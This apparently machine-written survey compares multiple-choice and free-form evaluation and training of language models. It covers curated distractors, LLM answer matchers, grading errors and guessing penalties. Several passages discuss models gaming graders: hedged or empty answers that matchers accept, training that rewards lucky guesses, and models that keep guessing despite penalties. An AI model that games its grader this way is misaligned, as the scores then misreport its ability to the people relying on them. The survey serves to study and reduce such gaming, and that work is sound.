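With the weakest distractor, Llama scored 49.4%, compared with 52.4% for a random one and 53.2% for the strongest. Qwen2 scored 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0% respectively. Weak distractors clearly lowered scores. The models soon answered many of the questions with weak distractors correctly in every rollout, which left nothing to learn from, and their responses became shorter. But the strongest distractor was less than a point better than a random one, which could be noise on 1,413 test questions. Even with the strongest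 distractor, Llama scored 5.4 points lower than it did after ten-option training.

Iterative distractor curation, the researchers' own method, goes further by writing new distractors for each question. It works as follows:

1. The model to be trained answers the question several times, and distractors that it never chooses lose their place.
2. A language model writes candidates for the empty places, and a candidate stays if it attracts at least one wrong answer.
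3. Once every place is full, the language model writes a challenger to the weakest distractor, which replaces it if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.
4. After seven rounds, the procedure keeps the set with the most working distractors and, among those, the one on which the model scores lowest.

A distractor that is too close to the right answer may also be correct. Over 35,000 rounds on 5,000 medical questions, a separate check found 652 candidate distractors that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". The whole procedure took about an hour and a half, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training.

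The researchers applied it to four-option medical exam questions and compared it with three ways of removing the options. The table gives the average accuracy on five medical tests.

| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original questions | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83% | 50.46% |
| Unsuitable questions dropped, options removed from the rest | 40.89% | 50.91% |
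| Questions rewritten by a language model | 40.36% | 50.49% |
| Curated distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are relative to the untrained models. Curation added 1.73 and 2.45 points over training on the original questions, and 1.73 and 0.99 points over the best way of removing the options.

Four of the five tests were multiple choice, and the researchers found that models do best on the format they trained on. The fifth, PubMedQA, asks for a short answer, but that answer is yes, no or maybe. Llama scored 77.6% on it after training with curated distractors and between 78.3% and 78.8% after training without options. The researchers attribute this gap to the difference in format. By the same reasoning, the other four tests favoured training with curated distractors.

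The evidence that the gains are repeatable is also limited. The researchers ran the medical comparison three times and report stable gains over training on the original questions. But the averages listed for training on the original questions, 39.33% and 48.59%, almost exactly match the untrained models' scores in the main results, so the check seems to compare curation with no training. In a separate test on law, curation beat training on the original questions by 2.7 points over three runs, but the test set had only about 100 questions.

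The paper's worked example doesn't help either. It uses a question about a heart murmur that the model always answered correctly, and the paper reports that curation made the question harder. But the three distractors listed after curation are the same three listed before it, presumably because the first list is a misprint.

Strong distractors may also harm training, because the update reinforces random guessing over honest attempts when those attempts usually end at a tempting wrong option. Curation should therefore work best on questions where the model sometimes reasons to the correct answer despite the distractors.

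### Questions made from text without short answers

Rewriting only works for questions with short answers, which rules out proofs and long explanations. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple choice to make such texts checkable. GPT-5 removes several important steps from a solution and writes plausible but incorrect replacements. The model being trained sees the solution with a gap and has to pick the original steps from nine options. For example, one item explains what happens when ammonia is added to copper sulfate solution, and the missing step is the reaction of ammonia with water.

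The method produced over 700,000 tasks from olympiad mathematics, programming problems without tests, and science textbooks. Lu and colleagues used them to continue training models that had stopped improving. One of these, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had levelled off after about 300 steps on an older collection of checkable problems. Further training on the old data lowered its average over 15 benchmarks by 0.79 points, while adding the new tasks raised it by 2.27 points.

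The two runs lasted 156 and 270 extra steps, but a smaller model showed the same pattern with equal computing time. Its science score rose by 3.48 points with the new tasks and 0.13 without them, and its mathematics score rose by 2.71 points with them and 0.63 without.

Most of the benchmarks ask for a written answer or a program, so practice at picking letters can't explain the gains. *Golden Goose* is therefore better evidence for training on multiple choice than the distractor experiments are. However, the comparison was with old data that the model had little left to learn from. Fresh free-form problems might have helped as much or more.

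Lu and colleagues also considered a free-form version, in which the model writes the missing steps and a language model compares them with the original. On the mathematics tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on more than 83% of the items, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning. A more capable model might follow the instructions better. In the multiple-choice version, most items were too easy with three options, because the model could find flaws in the two distractors. With nine options, the model answered over 70% of the items correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others.

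Items of medium difficulty give more useful updates. If a share p of a group's rollouts is right, subtracting the mean reward leaves 1 − p for each right rollout and −p for each wrong one. The average size of these numbers is

2p(1 − p),

which is 0.5 when half of the rollouts are right, about 0.1 when 5% are, and zero when all or none are.

But guessing can also make an item seem to be of medium difficulty. Sixteen random picks on a nine-option item include both right and wrong answers 85% of the time. Lu and colleagues call any item with mixed results effective, and report 13 times as many effective examples as in the old collection. Some of those items may contribute only noise. Most problems in the old collection have answers that are harder to guess, so the comparison exaggerates how much useful material the new tasks add.

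The options may also contain cues, because the correct steps come from the source text and GPT-5 wrote the distractors. HellaSwag is similar in that people wrote the correct endings and a model wrote the incorrect ones. A classifier that sees only the options could show how much the two styles differ.

Lu and colleagues also made 180,000 cybersecurity tasks from web pages. Training on them raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three cybersecurity benchmarks by 4.44 points. More than three quarters of that gain came from one multiple-choice benchmark, where the score rose from 63.4% to 73.8%. This result is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning that carries over to other formats.

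### Choosing the better of two responses

Creative writing and advice don't have correct answers, but developers often have pairs of responses with a record of which one people preferred. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turned about 20,000 such pairs into two-option questions. The model reads a request and two responses, reasons about them, and earns the reward for naming the preferred one.

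They compared this with the usual method, in which a reward model scores responses written by the model being trained. On seven benchmarks of writing, conversation and instruction following, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.76 after the two-option training and 37.47 after the usual method. Different prompts partly explain this 3.29-point difference, which shrank to 1.75 when both methods used prompts from the same collection. One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, accounted for nearly half of the 3.29 points. The advantage was 2.30 points for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model and only 0.50 for a model without reasoning training.

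Training only on two-option questions did not work well because the model's responses became very short, so the researchers added a small amount of ordinary reward-model training. The results therefore support using two-option questions as part of a mixture, and suggest that a model can learn something it can use in its own writing even when it has a 50% chance of guessing each answer correctly.

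### When to keep the options

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compare multiple choice with different alternatives. If a question has a short answer that a program can check reliably, rewriting it without options appears to do little harm. Akter and colleagues found a small advantage for free-form training. In the medical comparison, removing the options made almost no difference for Qwen2 and raised Llama's scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points, even though most of the tests were multiple choice. Rewriting requires a good grader, since one that rejects "thiamine" when the expected answer is "vitamin B1" penalizes correct answers in place of rewarding lucky guesses.

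Proofs and long explanations would often go unused in training if they were not turned into multiple-choice questions. For these texts, a reward that can be earned by guessing one time in nine can still be useful, provided that the model solves some of the questions.

The quality of the distractors depends on which model is answering. Those most tempting to DeepSeek V3.1 were slightly less useful than random ones for training Llama and Qwen2. Distractors can also become too easy for a model to reject as it trains, and the curation method chooses them only once, before training starts. Distractors that Qwen2.5-14B wrote for itself improved its medical average by 1.2 points over the originals, less than the gains for the smaller models. A stronger model might need new distractors several times during a run.

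The best choice of training questions may depend on the format of the final test. Practice with a similar number of options helps prepare a model for multiple-choice exams. For a model that will answer patients or write proofs, free-form tests should be used to compare training on curated options with training on rewritten questions. The medical study included only one such test, PubMedQA, which has three possible answers.

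## Does matching free-form answers to a reference measure ability better?

Without options, the model answers in its own words, and the tester needs a way to recognise the correct responses. Answer matching gives this job to a second language model, the matcher:

1. The model under test receives the question without options and writes a free-form answer.
2. The matcher receives the question, the reference answer and the response.
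3. The matcher decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer, and outputs 1 or 0.

If the question was originally multiple choice, the correct option becomes the reference answer and the distractors play no part.

The matcher doesn't have to know the subject. In the version that Chandak and colleagues used, its instructions say that it need not assess whether the response is correct. A response matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference answer, so "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog", but "dog" doesn't match a reference of "Labrador". A number matches if it is within 1% of the reference.

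Other ways of grading without showing the options each lack part of this. An LLM judge has no reference answer, so it has to work out whether the response is right. A string or symbolic comparison has the reference answer but accepts only the variations its programmer thought of. It may accept 0.5 for 1/2, but not thiamine for vitamin B1. Another method shows the model only the question, calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation, and counts the most likely option as its answer. The model doesn't write an answer and has no chance to reason first.

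String comparison often misgrades even short factual answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared it with human labels on 141 answers. Exact comparison with a list of reference answers rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any response that contained a reference answer reduced the false rejections to 19 but also accepted two wrong answers.

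A response can also contain the right words without giving them as its answer. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a grader that accepted responses beginning with "UNKNOWN" and mentioning the right value later. After the researchers rewrote its rules, the grader agreed with a person on 118 of 120 new responses. In both errors, the response again mentioned the right value without committing to it.

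Testers can combine exact comparison with grading by a language model. For its search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses exact comparison first and calls a language model only when the answer doesn't match the reference. This requires fewer model calls than grading every answer that way, and it lets correct paraphrases count. The language model never reviews answers that matched, but exact comparison seldom accepts a wrong answer.

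### Why comparing is usually easier than judging

To decide whether 475 is correct in the counting problem, a judge has to count the multiples of 3 and 7 without repeating the model's mistake, while a matcher only has to compare 475 with the reference answer, 428.

Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of answering questions and judging answers by imagining machines that never make a mistake. If a question has one correct answer, a machine that can produce it can also judge other answers by comparing them with its own. A machine that can only judge might have to check an enormous number of candidates to find the correct one. So judging could, in theory, be much easier than answering. But in their experiments on MMLU-Pro and MATH, models were about as accurate at judging every option correctly as at answering in free form, and smaller models were worse at judging. A judge without a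 reference answer is therefore likely to struggle with questions it couldn't answer itself.

The advantage can disappear when a question has many correct answers. Suppose the task is to draw a network in which the shortest route between two given points has four links. A program can quickly check any drawing by finding the shortest route. A matcher with one reference drawing would reject nearly every correct response, because countless networks have this property. Even checking whether a response is the reference network with its points relabelled can take a lot of computation. Chandak and colleagues also exclude translation, summarisation, proofs and programming from answer matching, and suggest running the code or giving a judge a detailed marking scheme instead.

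### How well do matchers agree with the correct marks?

Chandak and colleagues first tested graders on the hardest problems in MATH, where a symbolic program can supply the correct marks. The table shows how closely each method agreed with the program when marking Qwen2.5-7B's answers, measured by Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Likeliest option | 0.07 |
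| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

Giving DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer raised its score from 0.72 to 0.98. The reference answer also made a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters much more accurate than a judge with 671 billion parameters.

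An average score can look right even when individual marks are wrong. Judging each option separately gave Qwen2.5-7B almost the same average score as free-form answering, but a pi of 0.43 means the two methods disagreed on more than a quarter of the problems.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice because the matcher and the program grade the same response, whereas multiple choice requires a new attempt. A model that solves a hard problem once may fail it the next time. Such variation should produce as many undeserved failures as undeserved passes, but about 85% of the multiple-choice errors were undeserved passes, so it can explain at most about 30% of the disagreement. Together with the free-form score of 52%, these figures imply that the model picked the right option on about 60% of the problems it failed in free form.

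Two of the researchers graded the answers in ordinary language. On MMLU-Pro they graded 800 responses, 200 each from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. On GPQA Diamond they graded all four models' answers to all 198 questions, 792 in total. They used web search and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response and five minutes on each GPQA question with its four responses. The results cover the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA questions they judged suitable for free-form answers.

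On these questions, the larger DeepSeek and Llama matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3 matchers came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

The human graders also compared responses with the reference answer, under much the same rules as the matchers, including the 1% tolerance. The close agreement therefore shows that matchers can apply those rules as well as people do, but not that the reference answers are right. If a judge rejected a matching response because the reference answer was wrong, this comparison would count the rejection as the judge's error.

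### When the reference answer is wrong or incomplete

Feng and colleagues ran the test that exposes such errors. Their annotators labelled 384 responses from five question-answering systems, the newest from around 2023, as correct or incorrect. The annotators saw only the question and the response, and looked up the facts themselves. The graders included matchers based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which were given a list of reference answers.

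| Grader | Average credit for wrong answers | Average credit lost on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact comparison | 1% | 82% |
| Response contains a reference answer | 6% | 28% |
| Yes/no matcher | 3% | 20% |
| FactForm | 7% | 8% |

The yes/no matcher rejected about one correct answer in five. By the earlier formula for grading programs, a model that answers 80% of the questions correctly would score about 65%. In an earlier set of 624 responses, a similar matcher wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference list was incomplete.

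FactForm, Feng and colleagues' own grader, accepts a response that matches a reference answer unless it finds a material error. For other responses, it uses a note based on Wikipedia searches. The search terms come from the question alone, so a wrong response can't influence the evidence. FactForm accepts many correct answers that the matcher rejects, but it also gives wrong answers more credit than the matcher does.

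The 20% error rate probably overstates the error on newer benchmarks, because it was measured on questions from older trivia collections, where some reference answers were out of date. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a better result for a Qwen3-32B matcher. Of 500 responses, 286 exactly matched the reference answer or a listed alternative. The researchers reviewed the other 214 by hand and confirmed the matcher's decision on 210. The one clear false rejection came from a defective reference answer.

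Benchmark builders can prevent some of these errors when they write the questions. SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, called for questions with a single indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version, also stores an acceptable range with each numerical answer instead of applying one tolerance to all. For questions with several correct answers, the builder has to list every one that a model might reasonably give.

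### Which questions survive without their options?

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options, so a benchmark can lose most of its questions when converted to free form. Chandak and colleagues filtered MMLU-Pro automatically, then checked 800 of the remaining questions by hand. If those 800 were typical of the questions that passed the filter, only about 28% of the benchmark would survive both steps. The share may be a little higher, because they balanced the 800 across subjects, while the filter had kept more questions from subjects that convert well.

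Losing questions also changes what the benchmark tests. Questions in engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry often have numerical answers and are kept more often, while the number of questions in law, psychology and history fell sharply. A model's score on the free-form version may therefore differ from its multiple-choice score because of the subjects as well as the format. To measure the effect of the format, testers have to ask the same questions in both formats.

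Even then, unsuitable questions can distort the results. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) asked 18 models questions from GPQA Diamond with the options removed, apparently without filtering out questions that depended on the options. A panel of five matchers graded the responses. Every model failed on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, while in the multiple-choice version each question was answered correctly by at least one model. The researchers conclude that open-ended questions make models fail on the same questions.

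Some of the ten questions may have been unanswerable without their options, since Chandak and colleagues rejected 72 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Guessing could also hide shared failures in the multiple-choice version. If 18 models guess blindly on a four-option question, the chance that all are wrong is only 0.6%. The count of ten also depends on how strict the matching is. It rises to 19 if all five matchers must accept a response, and falls to 3 if one is enough.

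A better approach is to write questions that work in both multiple-choice and free-form formats from the start. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) generated questions about 116 occupations from publications by regulators and professional bodies, and checked that each one made sense by itself, had only one correct answer and had plausible distractors.

### Hedged answers and weak matchers

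A matcher needs a rule for responses such as "either 428 or 475", which contain the reference answer alongside a wrong one. *SanSi* (2026) has a separate label for responses that give several candidates, one of them right, and counts them as wrong. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) treats a response as a refusal if it gives an answer and then negates it, and uses the same label for incomplete and repetitive responses. *CompassVerifier* (2025) has separate labels for all of these faults.

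The evidence on deliberate hedging is fairly reassuring. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) found that hedged, multiple or wordy answers generally didn't raise scores, although one small matcher was far too lenient. *SanSi* also checked its matcher on easy cases. The matcher accepted all 9,144 responses that were identical to a reference answer and rejected all 499 that the researchers had moved to a different question. Those checks would catch a badly broken matcher, but they don't test how it handles hedged or partial answers.

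The risk is greater when the matcher supplies a training reward, because training can push a model toward empty answers that language-model graders accept. Chandak and colleagues didn't test their matchers under this kind of training. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score and being suspicious of a model that does well only under matching.

Testers can check whether the choice of matcher matters by grading the same responses with different matchers. Chandak and colleagues found no statistically significant changes in rankings when they used DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B as the matcher. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, the average free-form score varied only from 70.2% to 71.1% across three graders. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial exams that uses matching for its short answers, reports similar scores with GPT-5.1 and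 Claude Opus 5.5 as graders.

Raw agreement between two matchers can mislead, as it can between any two graders. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI models agreed on 96.6% of 32,640 responses, and on at least 94% at every level of difficulty. But at one level, only 3 to 9% of the answers were correct. Two matchers that each accept 6% of responses at random would agree 89% of the time, so 94% agreement there would give a pi of only about 0.47. Two matchers from the same developer may also make the same mistakes.

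Some researchers build specialised matchers, such as *CompassVerifier* and *SCI-Verifier*, instead of writing instructions for a general-purpose model. *AutoVerifier* (2026) learns comparison rules from a matcher's recurring errors and keeps those rules in a form people can read and edit. It did better than a matcher with instructions alone on four benchmarks. Explicit rules are useful because many disputed cases, such as how much rounding to allow, depend on a convention that the matcher can't infer from the two answers.

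### Reading the letter can also go wrong

Multiple choice also produces grading errors, because when a model writes out its reasoning, a program has to find the letter it chose. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic methods with human readings of 1,000 responses from eight small models. When the models reasoned first, rules that search for phrases such as "the answer is" agreed with people at a kappa of 0.84. xFinder, a language model fine-tuned to extract answers, reached about 0.90, and people agreed with each other at 0.97. With a fixed answer format and no request for reasoning, both automatic methods reached about 0.98.

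These errors can change a conclusion. On a corrected subset of MMLU, the rules failed to find an answer in 8.2% of the responses with reasoning. Models averaged 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format, so reasoning seemed not to help. When xFinder extracted the answers from the same responses, the averages were 60.3% with reasoning and 58.0% with the fixed format.

But xFinder sometimes answers the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave it responses that didn't settle on any option. In one version of this test, the larger xFinder model returned a letter 59% of the time, and 68% of those letters were correct, so the model being tested would have received credit for answers it hadn't given.

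xFinder also overlooks contradictions. In one response, the reasoning placed most Venus figurines in Europe, but the last line gave "B. Africa". The human readers treated such responses as having no valid answer. On 1,000 responses with contradictions of this kind, the larger xFinder model reported a problem in 1.9%. An examiner might reasonably mark the final letter anyway, but should decide on that rule before grading.

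### Rankings and costs

Removing the answer options lowers some models' scores more than others', so a multiple-choice ranking may not match a free-form one. Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models in both formats and found several statistically significant changes. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the free-form rankings. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. The researchers suggest that the models that rose were optimised for chat.

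Some of the movement may come from unsuitable questions. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro only when the researchers included the questions they had filtered out. Small samples also add noise. With 126 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of 4.4 points, so models with similar scores can easily change order.

Studies of more recent models found steadier rankings. The six news chatbots kept the same order in both formats. In *ORQA*, the leading group stayed the same, although Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.1 points ahead of GPT-5.4 with answer options and 1.1 points behind it without them. Multiple choice therefore seems good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but less reliable for comparing models that have similar scores or very different training.

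Answer matching need not cost more than multiple choice. Most of a test's cost comes from generating responses, and models write longer responses when given options. For the 17 models, the free-form test graded by DeepSeek-V3 cost no more in total than the multiple-choice test, and grading with Llama 4 Scout made the free-form test cheaper. Llama 4 Scout also agreed most closely with the human graders.

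These totals leave out the time spent deciding which questions are suitable. At five minutes per GPQA question, including the grading, two people would need about 33 hours in total for the whole set. A benchmark's builders only have to do this once, and Chandak and colleagues have published their selections.

### How current models score in both formats

How much scores drop without options varies greatly between tests. The last column of the table shows the multiple-choice score predicted from the free-form score by the solve-or-guess formula, assuming options help only through blind guessing.

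| Test | Models | Options | With options | Free-form | Predicted with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ORQA* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 62.4% | 53.1% | 60.9% |
| *ORQA* | GPT-5.4 | 6 | 60.3% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | Average of 11 | 4 | 66% | 51% | 63% |
| News questions | Average of 6 | 5 | 86.9% | 71% | 77% |
| Medical exams, *From Small to Large* | Average | 4 | 82.3% | 50.9% | 63.2% |

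Blind guessing is enough to explain the drop on *ORQA*. Its questions cover facts such as the permitted concentration of an anaesthetic gas, and a model that doesn't know the limit can't calculate it from the options. The averages are similar, but the options may still have given away the answer on some questions while a tempting distractor misled the model on others.

Blind guessing also explains most of the average drop on GPQA Diamond, but the best score fell from 91% to 77%, more than guessing alone would explain. The 77% free-form score is well above the 60% that Chandak and colleagues reported for their best model in 2025. The two studies used different selections of questions, so the difference isn't an exact measure of progress.

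In medicine, about 19 points of the drop remain after allowing for blind guessing. *ROUNDS* (2026) found a similar pattern on diagnosis questions, where seven models averaged 76.9% with options and 57.0% without. On one set of skin conditions, the average fell from 79.7% to 44.3%. On another, GPT-5 mini scored 100% with options and 84.8% without, so multiple choice could no longer measure its improvement. Ambiguous questions may again explain part of these drops.

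Free-form questions aren't always harder. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six difficult patient cases in both formats. In 16 of the 42 comparisons, the model passed in only one format, ten times in free form and six times with options. One case, about degeneration of the neck, accounts for six of those ten. Without that case, the models passed seven times in total with options and five times in free form, so the sample is too small to show which format is harder. The results do suggest that a well-chosen distractor can mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly.

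### A guessed answer still matches

Hiding the options removes the cues that the options-only classifier used, but it doesn't necessarily make a short answer harder to guess correctly. *From Small to Large* gives no free-form results for PubMedQA because that dataset's answers are always yes, no or maybe. A model can guess among those three even when they aren't listed.

Matching can even make a guess more likely to pass by accepting approximate numbers. Under the 1% rule, any whole number from 424 to 432 matches the reference answer of 428 in the counting problem, so the rough estimate of 429, which failed an exact check, would pass. A 1% tolerance is sensible for a measured quantity but not for a count, which is a good reason to set the acceptable range separately for each question.

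A matcher that follows its instructions also ignores how the model reached its answer. *SCI-Verifier* instructs the matcher to treat the reference answer as always correct, compare only the final answer, and disregard errors in the reasoning. A remembered formula or an extrapolated pattern can therefore earn the same mark as a derivation, as happened with the shortcut solutions to free-form problems.

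*VerifyBench* (2025) tests matchers both on the extracted final answer and on the complete response, which includes the reasoning. But the reference answer usually contains no steps to compare with that reasoning, so detecting a guess means judging most of the argument without a reference. DeepSeek-V3 did much worse at this than at matching.

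## Can guessing be made unprofitable while answers stay short?

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that multiple choice is poorly suited to testing writing and to questions without one right answer, and they want more free-form questions. But they would keep multiple choice for reading comprehension, objective facts, and tasks that consist of comparing answers, such as judging. They note that the popular alternative, having people or models rate responses to typical user requests, is hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game.

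Balepur and colleagues propose some repairs that change the questions and others that change the scoring so that guessing doesn't help. Schools seldom use such scoring, partly because it makes students anxious, but the researchers think it is fine to stress a language model. Their position paper has no experiments, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

Guessing a short answer is worthwhile when wrong answers carry no penalty and one lucky guess is enough to pass. A tester can penalize wrong answers, require several correct ones, or ask for something harder to guess.

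### Charging for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs λ points. A model that is right with probability q can expect

q − λ(1 − q)

points from answering. This is positive only if q is above λ/(1 + λ). To make answering pay only above a confidence of t, the tester sets the penalty to t/(1 − t). The table shows the expected points on a four-option question.

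| Penalty | Confidence needed | Blind guess | Two options left | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.50 | −4.00 | −1.00 |

*Check The Scoreboard* states the penalty of 1/3 in the prompt, the same penalty as in the traditional correction for guessing, and lets the model abstain. But the most likely of N options always has a probability of at least 1/N, so a model that knows which option is most likely never loses points on average by answering. A blind guess gains nothing on average, but the penalty gives the model no reason to abstain, and a model that has eliminated two options still gains a third of a point on average by guessing.

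A penalty of 1 removes that gain too, but any penalty makes the score depend on how readily a model guesses as well as on its knowledge. Suppose two models with the same knowledge each solve 40 of 100 questions and narrow the other 60 down to two options. With a penalty of 1/3, the model that guesses on the rest averages 60 points, and the one that abstains gets 40.

Elimination scoring, another method that Balepur and colleagues suggest, avoids this gamble. The model strikes out options it judges to be wrong and stops when it is unsure. One version could give a third of a point for each wrong option struck out and deduct a full point for striking out the right answer. Striking out one of four options at random then scores zero on average, while a model that can rule out two gets two thirds of a point without guessing. To find out how many questions the model solved, a tester would still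 have to count separately those on which it struck out all three wrong options.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that mainstream benchmarks should penalize wrong answers. They prove that when a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes. A model that admits uncertainty will therefore score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Of ten well-known benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but possibly less than for a fair response containing a false claim.

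Their proposal is to write the confidence threshold and the penalty into each question's instructions. If the penalty is secret, the best strategy depends on a number the model can't know, and no single model will be best at every penalty unless it is always right. If the instructions state it, one model can adapt to all of them. (Their examples include a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%. The formula gives 3.)

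### Do models respond to the penalty?

A model has to estimate its chance of being right and then act on the estimate. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps with ten models, stating penalties of up to 100 points in the prompt. The models still answered nearly every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, and telling them to use that confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

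Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' confidence is often useful but that the models fail to act on it.

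That reading is too generous for this benchmark. Even with the rule, all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. When most answers are wrong and errors are heavily penalized, almost any rule that discards answers will raise the score. GPT-4.1-mini's main problem was its high confidence in wrong answers. It reported an average confidence of 91%, and its calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 84 points.

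Confidence read from the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers may be more informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that this measure, after a statistical adjustment, predicted when GPT-4o would abstain. When the instructions gave no threshold, the model abstained half the time at a confidence of about 77%, which would be the right threshold for a penalty of 3.3. So a model can have its own threshold for abstaining and still fail to adjust it when the stated penalty changes. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) ran what it calls a "penalty-blind" study on 11 models, using prompts much like those of Wang and colleagues, with "I don't know" as a fifth option on medical and science questions.

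Some models don't abstain even when every available answer is wrong. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the correct option from ordinary questions and told the models in the instructions that they could answer "none". The eleven models still chose an option 12% to 97.5% of the time, depending on the model. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) adds a stated penalty to this kind of test, so choosing any option is sure to lose points.

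Training can teach a model to respond to the penalty, although an early attempt failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In a group of eight rollouts with two right answers and six wrong ones, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0 or 9 points, because the division cancels the wider gap in rewards that a larger penalty creates. The advantages depend on the penalty's size only in groups that also contain an abstention, and such groups were rare.

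He and colleagues therefore dropped the division. Questions with very large penalties would then have dominated training, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards on those questions. By the end, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, which leaves the threshold at t.

The result was a single model that adjusts to the stated accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the requested 90%. The shortfall was worst on SimpleQA Verified, where the model got only about 5% right when it had to answer everything. When it could abstain on that test, its accuracy on the questions it answered missed the target by 38 points on average. A 30-billion-parameter model missed by 37 points on the same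 test, but by only 7 on GPQA and almost zero on MMLU-Pro.

The method could also reduce the harm that guessable rewards do in training. On a four-option question that the model can't solve, with a target of 50%, a guess earns −0.25 on average and an abstention earns 0, so the update favours abstaining. Once all the rollouts abstain, the question causes no further updates, just as if its answer were unguessable. The model might also learn to abstain on questions it could have learned to solve, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. When the larger model had to answer everything, it got 64.1% right, against 64.0% after ordinary training. A tenth of the training examples had a target of zero, which may have helped.

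### Making one lucky answer insufficient

With linked questions, the tester asks m yes/no questions about the same problem and gives credit only if every answer is right. If the questions are independent, a blind guesser passes with probability 1/2^m. This method doesn't require a model to estimate its own confidence.

| Linked questions | Blind guesser | Right 75% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
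|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 32% | 81% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 10% | 66% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 36% |

Requiring correct answers to four questions instead of one cuts a guesser's chance of passing to an eighth of what it was and lowers a good solver's chance by 14 percentage points. With twenty questions, the good solver fails most of the time, so a test with too many questions measures how rarely a model makes mistakes instead of whether it can solve the problem.

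The calculation fails if one piece of information determines several answers. In the counting problem, whose answer is 428, an examiner might ask whether the number is above 400, above 420, below 440 and below 450. A model with a rough estimate of 429 answers all four correctly. Four thresholds divide the number line into only five regions, so at most five of the sixteen possible sets of answers are consistent. Asking whether the number is above 427 and whether it is above 428 is a much better test, because a model using that estimate gets the second question wrong.

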